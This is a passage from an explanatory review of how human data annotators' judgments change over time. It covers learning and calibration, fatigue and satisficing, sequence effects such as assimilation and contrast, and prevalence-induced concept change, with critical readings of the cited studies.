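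The researchers also tested the labels on language models. They gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a few labeled dialogues as examples, then asked it to find the techniques in 800 dialogues from the main phase. A technique counted as present if at least three of the five raters had marked it. They scored the model by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of techniques on both the model's and the raters' lists divided by the number on at least one list. If the model lists flattery and gratitude and the raters list flattery and liking, the score is one third.

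| Number of examples | Score with first labels | Score with second labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.452 | 0.453 |
| 10 | 0.487 | 0.496 |
| 30 | 0.521 | 0.536 |

Without any examples, the model scored 0.383. Thirty examples with the first labels raised the score by 0.138, and switching to the second labels raised it by another 0.015, about a tenth as much. The researchers also trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the labels, and it scored 0.268 with the first set and 0.275 with the second. When they counted a technique as present if only two raters had marked it, the difference between the two sets of labels was too small to distinguish from noise.

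The gain with 30 examples was larger than the variation between repeated runs. But every run used labels from the same 25 people, so the runs can't show whether other raters would improve in the same way.

A more serious problem is that the same raters also labeled the 800 test dialogues, after the calibration session. They produced the first set of training labels before the session and the second set after it. If the session moved everyone from one reasonable interpretation of "Liking" to another, the second set would match the test labels better without being more correct. So the experiment suggests that the raters' standards changed enough to affect a model slightly, but it can't show that those standards improved.

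### Teaching raters on purpose

Improvement is easier to measure when the questions have known answers. *Annotation Curricula to Implicitly Train Non-Expert Annotators* (Lee, Klie and Gurevych, 2021) tested whether people learn a task better if they start with easy items. Forty volunteers read tweets and chose which of six false beliefs about Covid-19 each one expressed. Medical experts had already chosen the correct answers. The researchers controlled the difficulty by making the five wrong options more or less similar to the right one.

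Everyone began with the same ten tweets, on which the groups did not differ significantly in speed or accuracy. The groups, of ten people each, then labeled the same 50 tweets in different orders. The group that went from easy to hard took 1,060 seconds on average, 43% less than the 1,853 seconds for the group with a random order. A third group, whose tweets were ordered by how well a language model predicted their words, took 1,273 seconds.

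The savings on a typical tweet were much smaller. With extremely long times capped, the easy-to-hard group averaged 21.2 seconds per tweet and the random group 27.3, a saving of 22%. Fifty tweets at 27.3 seconds each take only 1,365 seconds, so the total of 1,853 probably includes a few very long pauses. The median times were almost identical, at 18.0 and 18.2 seconds, so starting with easy tweets seems mainly to have kept people from getting stuck.

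Easy-first ordering had no clear effect on accuracy, which was 85.6% for the easy-to-hard group, 84.7% for the random group and 83.6% for the group whose items were ordered by the language model. But with only ten people per group, the study could have missed an improvement of three or four percentage points. Easy-first ordering also makes drift harder to measure. Because the items get harder, accuracy may fall even if the rater hasn't changed, and seeing only easy items at first may affect how raters judge the later ones.

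Training can improve accuracy on harder work. In *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) asked crowdworkers questions that took several web searches to answer. Like labeling, this task requires people to work out a good approach for themselves. The researchers assigned between 362 and 397 workers to each of five kinds of training, followed by five test questions.

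| Training | Correct answers | Minutes per question | Workers who finished at least one test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 8.3 | 53% |
| Answering two practice questions | 54% | 6.7 | 25% |
| Answering two practice questions, then seeing expert solutions | 51% | 6.7 | 26% |
| Checking two other workers' solutions | 55% | 9.5 | 44% |
| Reading two expert solutions | 61% | 9.6 | 52% |

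Reading expert solutions worked best, improving accuracy from 48% to 61%, a small effect by the usual standards (Cohen's h of 0.25). Among workers who finished all five questions, average accuracy was 50% without training and 61% with expert solutions, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. Workers dropped out at about the same rate in both groups, so the comparison is fairly trustworthy.

Practice alone is closer to what most raters get. It raised accuracy by six points, which was not statistically significant, and three quarters of the workers in that group left before finishing a test question, so those who stayed may have been more capable or determined to begin with. Practice made workers faster, whereas reading expert solutions made them slower and more accurate, so judging the training by speed would have favoured the wrong method.

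The workers' own opinions would also have been misleading. Those who had only practiced rated their training 3.44 out of 5 for improving their general search ability, while those who had read expert solutions rated theirs 3.25. This is a reason to be cautious about the rise in confidence that *How Annotation Trains Annotators* reports.

Seeing the expert solution after attempting a question helped less than reading it without an attempt. Doroudi and colleagues found that workers who received this feedback were less likely to make the common mistake of giving an intermediate step as the final answer. But on a question where that mistake didn't arise, they were right only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for workers with no training. The researchers suspect that these workers looked for their mistakes and didn't study the rest of the solution. Raters might read a quality reviewer's corrections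 in the same way.

In a second experiment, workers who checked a short solution by another worker and then a long one got 59% correct, the same as workers who read expert solutions. A subgroup of 34 workers who had checked a medium-length solution and then a very long one got 69%. The researchers picked out this subgroup after the experiment, so the result needs to be tested in a new experiment. In the first experiment, the correctness of the solution a worker checked had made no clear difference, but longer solutions had tended to help more. The workers may have been learning how thorough they were supposed to be.

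### When is a changed label a better one?

Organisers can use gold items, which have known answers, to check whether a rater is getting more answers right. Without gold items, they have to rely on weaker evidence. Greater agreement between raters is a better sign of improvement than speed or confidence, but raters can also converge on a shared mistake.

Blind review is a better test of whether a rater has learned something. The organisers collect items that the rater has labeled differently on two occasions, and show outside experts both labels without saying which came first. If the experts prefer the later label in 70 cases out of 100, the rater has probably learned something. If they prefer it in about 50, the rater's labels have changed without getting better. The experts shouldn't have attended the rater's calibration sessions, because hearing the same explanations might lead them to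 favor the later labels.

What the rater has learned also matters. If they now understand a rule in the guidelines that they had missed, their later labels are better, and the organisers should redo the early ones. If the guidelines don't cover the case and the rater has drawn a new boundary, neither set of labels is better until the organisers decide which boundary they want. *Machine Teaching* recommends dividing a category into parts from the start. If raters mark botanical gardens separately, the organisers can decide later whether to count them as gardening, and nobody has to relabel the pages.

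This is harder to do when raters choose the chatbot answer they prefer. The rater in the earlier example, who came to care more about facts than about a warm tone, may have learned to check facts, which the developers would welcome. Or they may have read so many friendly answers that the friendliness now irritates them. In that case, the rater's early choices may be a better guide to what users want, because most users haven't read thousands of the chatbot's answers.

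## Does fatigue make labels worse?

Three different problems are called fatigue. A rater may tire during a session and recover after a rest. They may get bored after weeks of the same work, which a night's sleep won't fix. Or they may satisfice, which means doing the least work that the organisers will accept. A rater who satisfices may not be tired at all, and may do it because they have noticed how little of the work anyone checks.

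| | Accuracy | Speed | Runs of the same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Falls late in a session, recovers after rest | Slower, then perhaps rushed | Longer late in a session |
| Boredom | Falls over weeks, with little recovery overnight | Probably faster, with more lapses | Longer from week to week |
| Satisficing | Stays just high enough to pass | Fast | Longer if one label usually passes |

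Speed is hard to interpret as a sign of fatigue. *Will Break for Productivity* (2017) lists slow routine decisions as a symptom of mental exhaustion, but suggests that people may start rushing once they become impatient. Long runs of one label may be a cause of fatigue as well as a sign of it. According to *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning using a mood and fatigue-aware Recommender* (2025), repeating a label makes raters more tired and distracted, so they are more likely to mislabel the next item if it needs a different label.

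Raters can tire quickly, but tired raters don't necessarily give worse labels. *Cognitive Depletion in the Wild* (2017) cites laboratory studies in which people tired within 20 minutes to two hours, depending on the task. Participants in *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) began to show signs of fatigue after an hour of labeling.

### Nine million labels with little decline

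The main evidence that labels don't get worse over time comes from *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), which examined about nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some workers wrote short descriptions of parts of images over nine months. Others wrote questions and answers about images, or checked such answers, over three months.

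The researchers counted a description or answer as accurate if most of the other workers who voted on it said it was true. For the checking task, they compared each worker's vote with the majority. The researchers themselves agreed with 98.2% of a sample of 1,000 majority decisions. They also sent 15,000 items to new voters six months later, and the new majority matched the old one 99.3% of the time. If the original voters' standards had drifted together, the new voters would probably have disagreed with them more often.

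The researchers then compared the start and end of each worker's time on a task, for workers who had completed at least 100 tasks:

| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The median time worked in these groups ranged from 6 to 23 hours, and the busiest 1% of workers who described images worked the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days. Workers who checked answers sped up from 4.5 seconds per answer to under 3.4, while agreeing with the majority slightly more often.

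The writing did become more repetitive. Hata and colleagues found that the share of unique two-word sequences within each pair of consecutive tasks fell from 82.4% to 78.4% for descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions. They counted 7% of workers who described images and 2% of those who wrote questions as satisficing, meaning that they ended up writing nearly the same generic sentences for every image. These percentages are rough because the cutoff depended on the one worker whose writing varied most. The generic sentences were true, so they did not lower the accuracy figures.

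Workers' early accuracy predicted their later accuracy well. A worker's accuracy on their first five question-writing tasks, which contained 70 questions and answers, predicted their accuracy over the last tenth of their tasks with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. Predicting the overall average for every worker gave an error of 6.9 points. Using the first 200 tasks and a fitted learning curve cut the error to 1.4 points, but this overstates how well the method predicts later work. The test included anyone with at least 200 tasks, and for a worker with 210, about half of the last tenth falls within the first 200.

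### Do raters do the least they can get away with?

Workers might have been consistent because they were all doing the minimum needed to get paid. To test this, Hata and colleagues had 1,134 workers judge whether phrases correctly described parts of images. Each task had 58 phrases, including three gold items. A worker's rating was the share of their last 30 gold items they had labeled correctly.

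The researchers randomly assigned each worker a rating threshold, either a strict 96%, which allowed one mistake in 30, or a lenient 70%. They rejected a task if the worker's rating was below the threshold and the worker got any of the task's gold items wrong. Some workers could see their rating and the threshold, while others learned only whether each task had passed.

| Threshold | Average rating, if visible | Average rating, if hidden |
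|---|---|---|
| 96% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| 70% | 93.6% | 93.3% |

Neither the threshold nor its visibility had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Workers who knew they needed only 70% still averaged almost 94%. The threshold mainly affected which workers stayed. Of the 267 workers who could see that they had to reach 96%, 200 stopped working once their rating fell below it. When workers could see that the threshold was 70%, almost everyone who fell below it carried on, and many climbed back above 96%.

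This is good evidence that workers don't deliberately lower their accuracy to the required minimum. But the gold items were very easy. One asked whether "a very tall sailboat" described a picture of a woman in a white dress. A worker could reject that while barely thinking about the difficult phrases. The experiment was also short for most people. The average worker did about ten four-minute tasks, which is too little to show much about boredom over weeks.

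### Where the result may not apply

Hata and colleagues suggest that the Mechanical Turk workers' accuracy may have held up because they could rest or leave when they felt tired. A salaried rater with a shift to finish and a daily target has less freedom to do that.

The comparison also leaves out most of the people who tried the tasks, because only 128 of the 2,179 workers who wrote questions completed 100 tasks. Those 128 produced 70.5% of the annotations, so the result applies to most of the labels a company would receive. It is much weaker evidence about the people who got bored or careless and quit early.

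The study also measured time as a share of each worker's total tasks, which mixes work from many sessions, some of it done fresh and some done tired. If workers' accuracy fell by five points every evening and recovered every morning, the graph would still be flat. So the study is good evidence against a decline over weeks, but weak evidence about the effect of tiredness within a session.

The tasks also had fairly clear answers. Raters' standards have less room to change when they judge whether a dog is jumping for a frisbee than when they judge whether a chatbot's answer is condescending.

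### Falling agreement among three students

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller project that went much less smoothly. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, a southern African language, labeled 3,555 Setswana tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After some training, they worked through seven batches of 500 tweets between mid-March and late May.

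Kappa among the students fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh and last. The steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. This version of kappa assumes that people guessing at random would use the five labels equally often, and so would agree a fifth of the time. Under that assumption, a typical pair of students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last.

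Speed doesn't explain the drop. The students got faster, from a median of about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but the largest speedup came between the first two batches, when agreement was stable. Tweets that caused disagreement also took about as long to label as the others.

The researchers put more weight on runs of identical labels. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches, most consistently for two of the students. They interpret this as a sign that the students were labeling without paying much attention.

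Runs of that length can easily occur without any autopilot. A run ends when two neighboring labels differ. If the tweets are in random order and the rater judges each on its merits, the average run length is

1 / (1 − Σp²),

where p is the share of each label and the sum covers all the labels. In the finished dataset, about 15% of tweets were positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives an average run of 1.6. A rater who used the same three labels for 10%, 30% and 60% of tweets would average about 1.9. The students' runs may therefore have grown because they came to use one label more often. That could be drift too, but it would be a change in standards and not a lapse in attention. Shuffling each student's labels within a batch and measuring the runs again would show how much of the increase was due to the mix of labels.

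### Does labeling at the same time improve agreement?

Abdulmumin and colleagues found that the best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students had labeled a tweet.

| Time between the first and last student's label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

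They recommend that everyone finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, or label together in shared online sessions. One reason they give is that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly.

But the average gap between labels grew as the project went on, from less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the seventh. The first three batches fell during normal lectures, the fifth coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, and the seventh overlapped with preparation for the end of the semester. Anything that got worse over those months, such as tiredness or pressure from coursework, would make long gaps look harmful even if they had no effect. Comparing tweets with short and long gaps within the same batch would be a fairer test.

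The kappa of 0.98 is also suspiciously high. At 9 to 20 seconds per tweet, three people who label the same tweet within a minute can be only a few tweets apart in the queue. This happened 901 times, so the students must often have started together and kept pace. The software didn't show them each other's labels, but they may have been in the same room and talked about the tweets.

The other rows of the table fit this explanation better than they fit gradual drift. Kappa was 0.80 whether the gap was a few minutes or most of a day, and only the tweets labeled within a minute had much higher agreement. A person's standards are unlikely to change a lot in ten minutes and then hold steady until the evening. The group from 1 to 60 minutes had only 120 tweets, though, so its kappa is less certain than the others.

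If the students did talk, their early agreement was inflated. Suppose they labeled two thirds of the first batch within a minute of each other, with a kappa of 0.98, and the rest with a kappa of 0.80. The whole batch would then have the reported kappa of 0.92. Independent agreement would have fallen from about 0.80 to 0.60, which is still a substantial decline but much smaller than the reported one.

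Agreement also can't show which student changed. One may have become quicker to call a tweet negative while the other two stayed the same, or all three may have become less careful. Most of the disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral, which is hard to tell when a political comment is indirect or ironic. The researchers recommend relabeling a small fixed set of tweets at the start of every batch, which would have shown how each student changed.

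### What a decline looks like in one person

The nine raters mentioned earlier, whose accuracy fell sharply within a session, were a small minority. Mou and colleagues found them in CIFAR-10H, a set of image labels from 2,571 crowdworkers who each sorted 200 images and answered ten attention checks. Only 18 workers (0.7%) lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second hundred images. The nine were the ones in that group who passed the checks.

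Chance probably explains few of these falls in accuracy. If a worker's accuracy were steady at 95%, about the average, chance would cause a fall of more than ten points in fewer than one session in a thousand, though such falls would be more common among less accurate workers. The images weren't unusually hard either, because other people stayed accurate on them.

The declines took different forms. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse, as if they had stopped trying. Another's accuracy fell to about 15% for a short stretch around the middle of the session and then recovered completely. A third improved at first, was nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered. Some of the nine who failed the attention checks were close to guessing for most of the session, so they probably never paid much attention.

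Comparing the first and second halves of a worker's labels will miss many lapses. A worker who loses concentration for 15 images and then recovers may lose fewer than ten points over a hundred images. If the lapse spans the midpoint, the two halves may show almost no difference. The 0.7% figure therefore counts only large, lasting declines, and shorter lapses may be more common.

### Do short breaks help?

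Breaks can encourage people to keep working, but there is little evidence that they improve labels. In *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013) gave Mechanical Turk workers at least an hour's worth of tasks. Workers got breaks with a comic, breaks with a small gambling game, or no breaks, with 30 workers for each combination of break and task.

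Workers who rated Wikipedia articles did more tasks with either kind of break, about three times as many with the game and four and a half times as many with the comic, according to the fitted model. For workers who judged whether two database entries referred to the same thing, only the comic increased the number of tasks. For those who identified the subjects of images, the game roughly halved the number, perhaps because it interrupted quick and easy work.

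Accuracy and speed improved slightly with breaks, but the improvements were not statistically significant. With 30 workers per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The breaks may also have kept tired workers from leaving, which would hide part of any improvement.

Studies that let people choose their own breaks can underestimate the benefit of resting, because people may rest when they are struggling. *Understanding Cognitive Depletion in Novice NMR Analysts* (2017) followed beginners interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance data, which chemists use to identify substances. Participants showed more signs of fatigue over time, and those who took breaks showed more confusion and slower decisions just beforehand. The study found no significant difference between people who took breaks and people who didn't, but breaks could still have helped those who took them.

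### Do tired professionals decide differently?

The best-known evidence that tiredness changes judgment comes from Israeli parole hearings. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pessoa (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, analyzed 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges over 50 days. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges ruled in the prisoner's favor about 65% of the time at the start of each session, and the rate fell to nearly zero by the end. The researchers suggested that tired judges fall back on the easier choice of leaving the prisoner's situation as it is.

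This explanation holds only if the order of cases is unrelated to their merits. Danziger and colleagues argued that it was unrelated, because the order depended almost entirely on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and judges chose their breaks without knowing what the next cases involved. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied that prisoners seen soon after a break were more likely to have a lawyer.

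Glöckner pointed out that the approval rate can fall towards the end of a session even if the judge never tires, because favorable rulings took longer than unfavorable ones (7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2). If a judge plans to stop after about an hour, a session full of rejections has room for eleven cases, while a session full of approvals has room for only eight. An eleventh case therefore occurs only in sessions with many rejections, which lowers the approval rate at that position. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, a study of bank credit officers, notes that a simulation confirmed this could inflate the apparent effect of fatigue.

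Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), two of whom had worked on the original study, analysed new data from the same setting in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*. They found a similar but weaker pattern, which remained when they compared only prisoners with lawyers or only those without. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and concluded that planned session lengths were probably not the main cause. The effect may be real, but the original fall from 65% to nearly zero is a poor estimate of its size.

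Researchers have reported similar patterns in medicine. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites studies in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shift went on and more opioids for back pain late in the day. Fatigue may not be the cause, since patients who come in at four in the afternoon may differ from those who come in at nine.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) found a good way to avoid this problem in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They studied 231,076 calls to 174 nurses who answer a Swedish medical advice line and rate how urgently each caller needs care. Morning and afternoon shifts overlap for a few hours, and the system assigns callers to whoever is free, so nurses on both shifts drew callers from the same pool. During the overlap, the morning nurses had been working for 6.5 hours on average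 and the afternoon nurses for 0.6 hours.

The researchers fixed their hypotheses and methods before they saw the data. They expected tired nurses to give higher urgency ratings, because sending someone to a doctor is the safe choice. They also expected them to choose their own most common rating for each type of problem more often, much as a tired rater might keep giving the same label. Neither happened to any meaningful extent. The morning nurses' ratings were about 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale, and their odds of choosing their usual rating were 7% higher. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance. Nurses were also no more likely to give higher ratings or choose their usual rating before a break than after it.

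Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of callers around eight in the morning, 19.3% around six in the evening and 21.1% around midnight. This is probably because different people call at night, when other clinics are closed, but a simpler analysis would have made the increase look like fatigue. Comparisons between examiners' day and evening shifts can have the same kind of problem.

Andersson and colleagues measured how the nurses' ratings shifted, but not whether the ratings were correct. A tired nurse who made more mistakes in both directions could have had the same average rating. The nurses also had software that guided them through each caller's symptoms, which may have protected them from lapses.

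Some studies of accuracy do find a decline. *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue* (2023) estimated how tired doctors were from the notes they wrote. When estimated fatigue was one standard deviation higher, the doctors' tests for a serious heart condition were 17.9% less likely to find it. But a confusing patient might lead even a fully alert doctor to write an unusual note and order an unnecessary test. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. Late morning is an odd time for exhaustion, so something other than tiredness may have contributed to the drop.

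### How stable averages can hide real declines

Average accuracy can stay stable while individual workers change, because gains and losses cancel out. Among Hata and colleagues' question writers, average accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but individual workers' accuracy changed by an average of 3.1 points in one direction or the other. These figures imply losses of 2.0 points per worker and gains of 1.1, averaged over the whole group. Among workers who checked answers, gains outweighed losses by about the same amount. Some of this change is noise from measuring each worker on a limited number of items, but some workers may really have improved and others declined.

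Large declines can also be too rare to affect the average much. If each of the 18 workers in CIFAR-10H had lost 30 points, the average over all 2,571 workers would have fallen by only 0.2 points. Their mistakes would also have done little damage to the dataset, since each image had about 51 labels and the other workers would have outvoted them.

Fatigue does more damage when a few people do most of the labeling. In the datasets that Hata and colleagues studied, the busiest 20% of workers did about 90% of the tasks. In the Setswana project, each student supplied a third of the labels. If one of them had become careless in April, there would have been no large group of other raters to outvote them, and agreement would have dropped immediately.

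Hata and colleagues suggest that organisers can use fewer gold items once they have identified good workers, because a worker's quality hardly changes. This makes sense as a way to save money when a large crowd gives each item several labels. But the CIFAR-10H worker who was nearly perfect for 120 images would have passed any test at the start. When each item gets only one or two labels, organisers need to include a few gold items throughout the work, including late in long sessions.

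## How do the items already seen change the next judgment?

A rater's judgment of an item can depend on the items that came just before it. Assimilation pulls the judgment towards those earlier items, and contrast pushes it away from them. If an essay that deserves 10 points out of 20 comes right after one that deserves 18, a rater prone to assimilation might move the score a tenth of the way towards 18, giving 10.8. A rater prone to contrast might move it equally far the other way, giving 9.2. If the previous essay had deserved 4, assimilation would have produced a 9.4 and contrast a 10.6.

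With only two labels, contrast is hard to distinguish from the gambler's fallacy, the belief that even a short random sequence should balance out. A rater who expects about half the answers to be harmful may feel that a harmless one is due after four harmful ones in a row.

### From one item to the next

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for these effects in crowdworkers' labels. They predicted each label from the worker's previous label, while holding the correct label constant:

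label = β₀ + β₁ × (previous label) + β₂ × (correct label) + noise.

If workers judge each item on its merits, β₁ is zero. A positive value suggests assimilation, and a negative value suggests contrast or the gambler's fallacy.

In tasks with two possible answers, workers were less likely to give an answer if they had just given it (β₁ was negative). Workers who had just said that one sentence followed from another had about 17% lower odds of saying so for the next pair. When workers judged which of two events happened first, the odds of repeating an answer were about 40% lower, which would reduce a 50% chance to about 38%. These figures exclude workers who gave every item the same label. Excluding the most repetitive workers can make the rest appear to alternate, but Mathur and colleagues found a similar pattern among workers they had selected for accuracy.

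When workers used a 100-point slider to rate how well machine translations kept the original meaning, their scores shifted towards the previous score, an effect called assimilation. Among careful workers, a previous score one standard deviation higher raised the next score by 0.03 standard deviations. Among workers whose scores the organisers had rejected as poor, it raised the next score by 0.19. The effect among careful workers shrank from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item batch to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they were still working out how to use the scale at the start.

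Mathur and colleagues also compared translations that followed a high-scoring one with translations that followed a low-scoring one, and found a gap of 0.18 standard deviations. An effect of 0.03 would produce a gap of about 0.07. The 0.18 gap isn't adjusted for the translations' real quality, so it may reflect good translations following good ones by chance. But the 0.03 estimate is probably too low, because it was calculated as if the workers' average score were correct. That average shares some of the bias, since all the workers saw each batch in the same order.

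### Assimilation among essay raters

Trained examiners can show assimilation too. Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (*Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, 2017) studied 88 raters who spent five days scoring English essays for a college entrance examination in China. Two raters scored each of 67,500 essays out of 20, and a third rater scored any essay on which their scores differed by four points or more. The raters received the essays in random order.

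For every score, the researchers calculated what share of the rater's previous nine scores were high (16 or more). Their model adjusted for the student's marks on other parts of the test and gave each essay and each rater its own average level. Statisticians call this a cross-classified model because each score belongs to both an essay and a rater, and neither grouping fits inside the other.

A score was 1.79 points higher when all nine previous scores were high than when none were, but nine high scores in a row are very rare. A more ordinary change, from one high score to four, added about 0.6 points, or 13% of a standard deviation. The effect also varied a lot between raters. Going from no high scores to nine added 4.5 points for one rater and close to zero for another.

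Experienced raters showed less assimilation. The 1.79-point effect was about 0.12 points smaller for each earlier examination a rater had worked on, or roughly a third smaller for five more examinations. Experience made no clear difference to how strict raters were overall. Raters may have learned from the examinations to keep to the scoring guide, but organisers may also invite back the people who were consistent from the start. Raters who often disagreed with their colleagues showed more assimilation, which fits either explanation.

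Part of the effect could be slower drift in a rater's severity. If a rater is lenient all Tuesday afternoon, their last nine scores will tend to be high and so will the next one, even if no essay influences the score of another. In the model, each rater's severity is constant over the five days, so a lenient afternoon could look like assimilation. Because at least two people scored every essay, an analyst could check this by replacing the rater's previous nine scores with another rater's scores for the same essays. Those scores also reflect how good the essays were but don't depend on the first rater's leniency that afternoon.

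It isn't clear when to expect assimilation and when to expect contrast. Zhao and colleagues note that earlier experiments mostly found contrast, but in these, untrained people usually scored a few essays in an arranged order. They suggest that experienced raters who score many similar essays under pressure work almost automatically, which encourages assimilation. However, a study of the United States medical licensing examination used a similar statistical method and found contrast.

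In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), one rater described something like contrast. After several subjective texts in a row, this person felt they had started looking for signs of objectivity and had rated the next texts as more objective. This impression may be wrong, since raters can misjudge how their own ratings change, as the study of "annoying" labels showed.

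### Why random order is only a partial remedy

When organisers shuffle the essays, a middling essay is as likely to follow a weak one as a strong one, so the bias favours no particular kind of essay and roughly cancels out over thousands of them. But shuffling doesn't correct individual scores. The essay that got 10.8 because it followed a strong one keeps its extra 0.8 points, even if other essays lose as much.

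Mathur and colleagues expect the bias from previously seen items to do little harm when researchers compare whole translation systems, because each system's average covers many sentences. But the scores of individual translations remain biased, which is a problem for anyone who uses them to study errors or train an automatic scoring program.

Averaging several raters' scores for each item reduces the effect of previous items if each rater sees a different order. If the previous items typically shift a score by 0.4 points, the average of four raters will typically be off by only 0.2. If all the raters see the same order, they share much of the same bias, and averaging won't remove it. In the translation data, averaging 15 workers' scores reduced the gap between scores given after high-scoring translations and those given after low-scoring ones only from 0.18 to 0.12.

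### Learning what range to expect

As raters see more items, they learn how good or bad the rest are likely to be. Someone scoring their first chatbot answer has little to compare it with, so they may avoid extreme scores in case something much better or worse comes later.

Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, describe this with a simple formula. If an item ranks r-th from the bottom among the t items seen so far, the rater gives it a score of

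r / (t + 1)

on a scale from 0 to 1, plus some noise. The first item always gets 1/2, however good it is. The second gets 2/3 if it is better than the first and 1/3 if it is worse. The formula gives the best and worst of five items more extreme scores the later they appear:

| Position | Score if it is the best item | Score if it is the worst item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
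| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

The early caution is sensible. On average, t items in random order divide the full range into t + 1 equal parts, so the best guess is that the r-th item from the bottom sits r / (t + 1) of the way up. Wang and Pananjady prove that this rule gives the smallest average squared error for a rater who knows nothing about the items in advance.

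They then tested the idea on 240 online workers, who each saw five circles of different sizes, one at a time. For each circle, the workers chose one of ten bands, from the smallest 10% to the largest 10%, and couldn't go back. Two workers saw each of the 120 possible orders, so every circle appeared equally often in every position.

The circles' average scores were close together in the first position and spread out later. The two smallest circles got lower scores the later they appeared, and the largest got somewhat higher ones. Even in the first position, larger circles scored higher, which the formula doesn't predict. The workers had seen some shapes in the instructions and could guess that no circle would be bigger than the screen.

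The formula always puts neighboring items in the right order, but it can reverse items that are further apart. In another experiment, 50 workers saw the smallest of five circles first, then the three largest, then the second smallest. The formula gives 1/2 to the first circle and 1/3 to the last, although the last is larger. Of the 25 workers who correctly remembered which of the two was larger, 16 still gave scores that didn't match what they remembered.

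Wang and Pananjady also showed 25 workers five small circles followed by five large ones, and showed another 25 the five large circles twice. The average score for the last five circles was 8.99 out of 10 in the group that started with small circles and 6.78 in the other, although the circles were identical. But the instructions asked workers to compare each circle with all the others they would see, so different scores were correct. Workers with perfect knowledge of the ten circles would have given average scores of 8 and 5.5. A rater whose guidelines define a good answer shouldn't adjust scores in this way, and the experiment doesn't measure how much such raters do.

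If the mix of items is stable, early caution should wear off quickly. A rater's estimate of where a middling item ranks will typically be off by about 22 percentage points after five items, but by only about 5 after 100. Organisers can shorten this phase with practice items that cover the whole range. If the items change, as they do when raters judge a chatbot that keeps improving, the rater's sense of the range will go out of date.

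### When examples of a category become rare

A change in the mix of items can also shift the boundary of a category. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found that people widen a category when its examples become rare. In the first of their seven studies, 21 students viewed 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and judged whether each was blue.

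For some students, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout, and their judgments stayed almost the same. For the others, that share fell from 50% to 6% between the 200th and 350th dots. By the end, these students were more likely to call the in-between shades blue than at the start.

The effect appeared even when the researchers told students that blue dots would become rarer, and even when they asked students to judge the same color the same way each time. Offering $10 to each of the five most consistent students reduced the effect but didn't remove it. When blue dots became more common instead, students counted fewer shades as blue.

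More complicated judgments changed in the same way. When threatening faces became rare, students were more likely to call a neutral face a threat. When clearly unethical research proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

Something similar could happen to people who label chatbot answers. If a chatbot becomes safer, its raters may begin to flag milder answers as harmful, and their labels would then understate the improvement. This would still be within-rater drift, even though a change in the items caused it. Having raters unknowingly relabel borderline answers from before the improvement could reveal the drift.

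In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor discuss one explanation, that people judge an item partly by its rank among those they have seen recently. When almost all the dots are purple, a bluish purple dot is bluer than most of them. In a later experiment they cite, Levari made the rare examples more extreme so that the ambiguous items kept the same relative position, which reduced or eliminated the effect. They also cite studies of body size in which the effect appeared in judgments of women but not of men, so the effect may depend on what people already believe about a category.

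Feedback can reverse the effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, analyzed 51 online workers who judged whether dots were blue, both with and without being told the right answer after each one. When blue dots became rare, the workers widened their category of "blue" without feedback and narrowed it with feedback. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice how seldom they are saying "blue" and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes come from saying "blue" too often.

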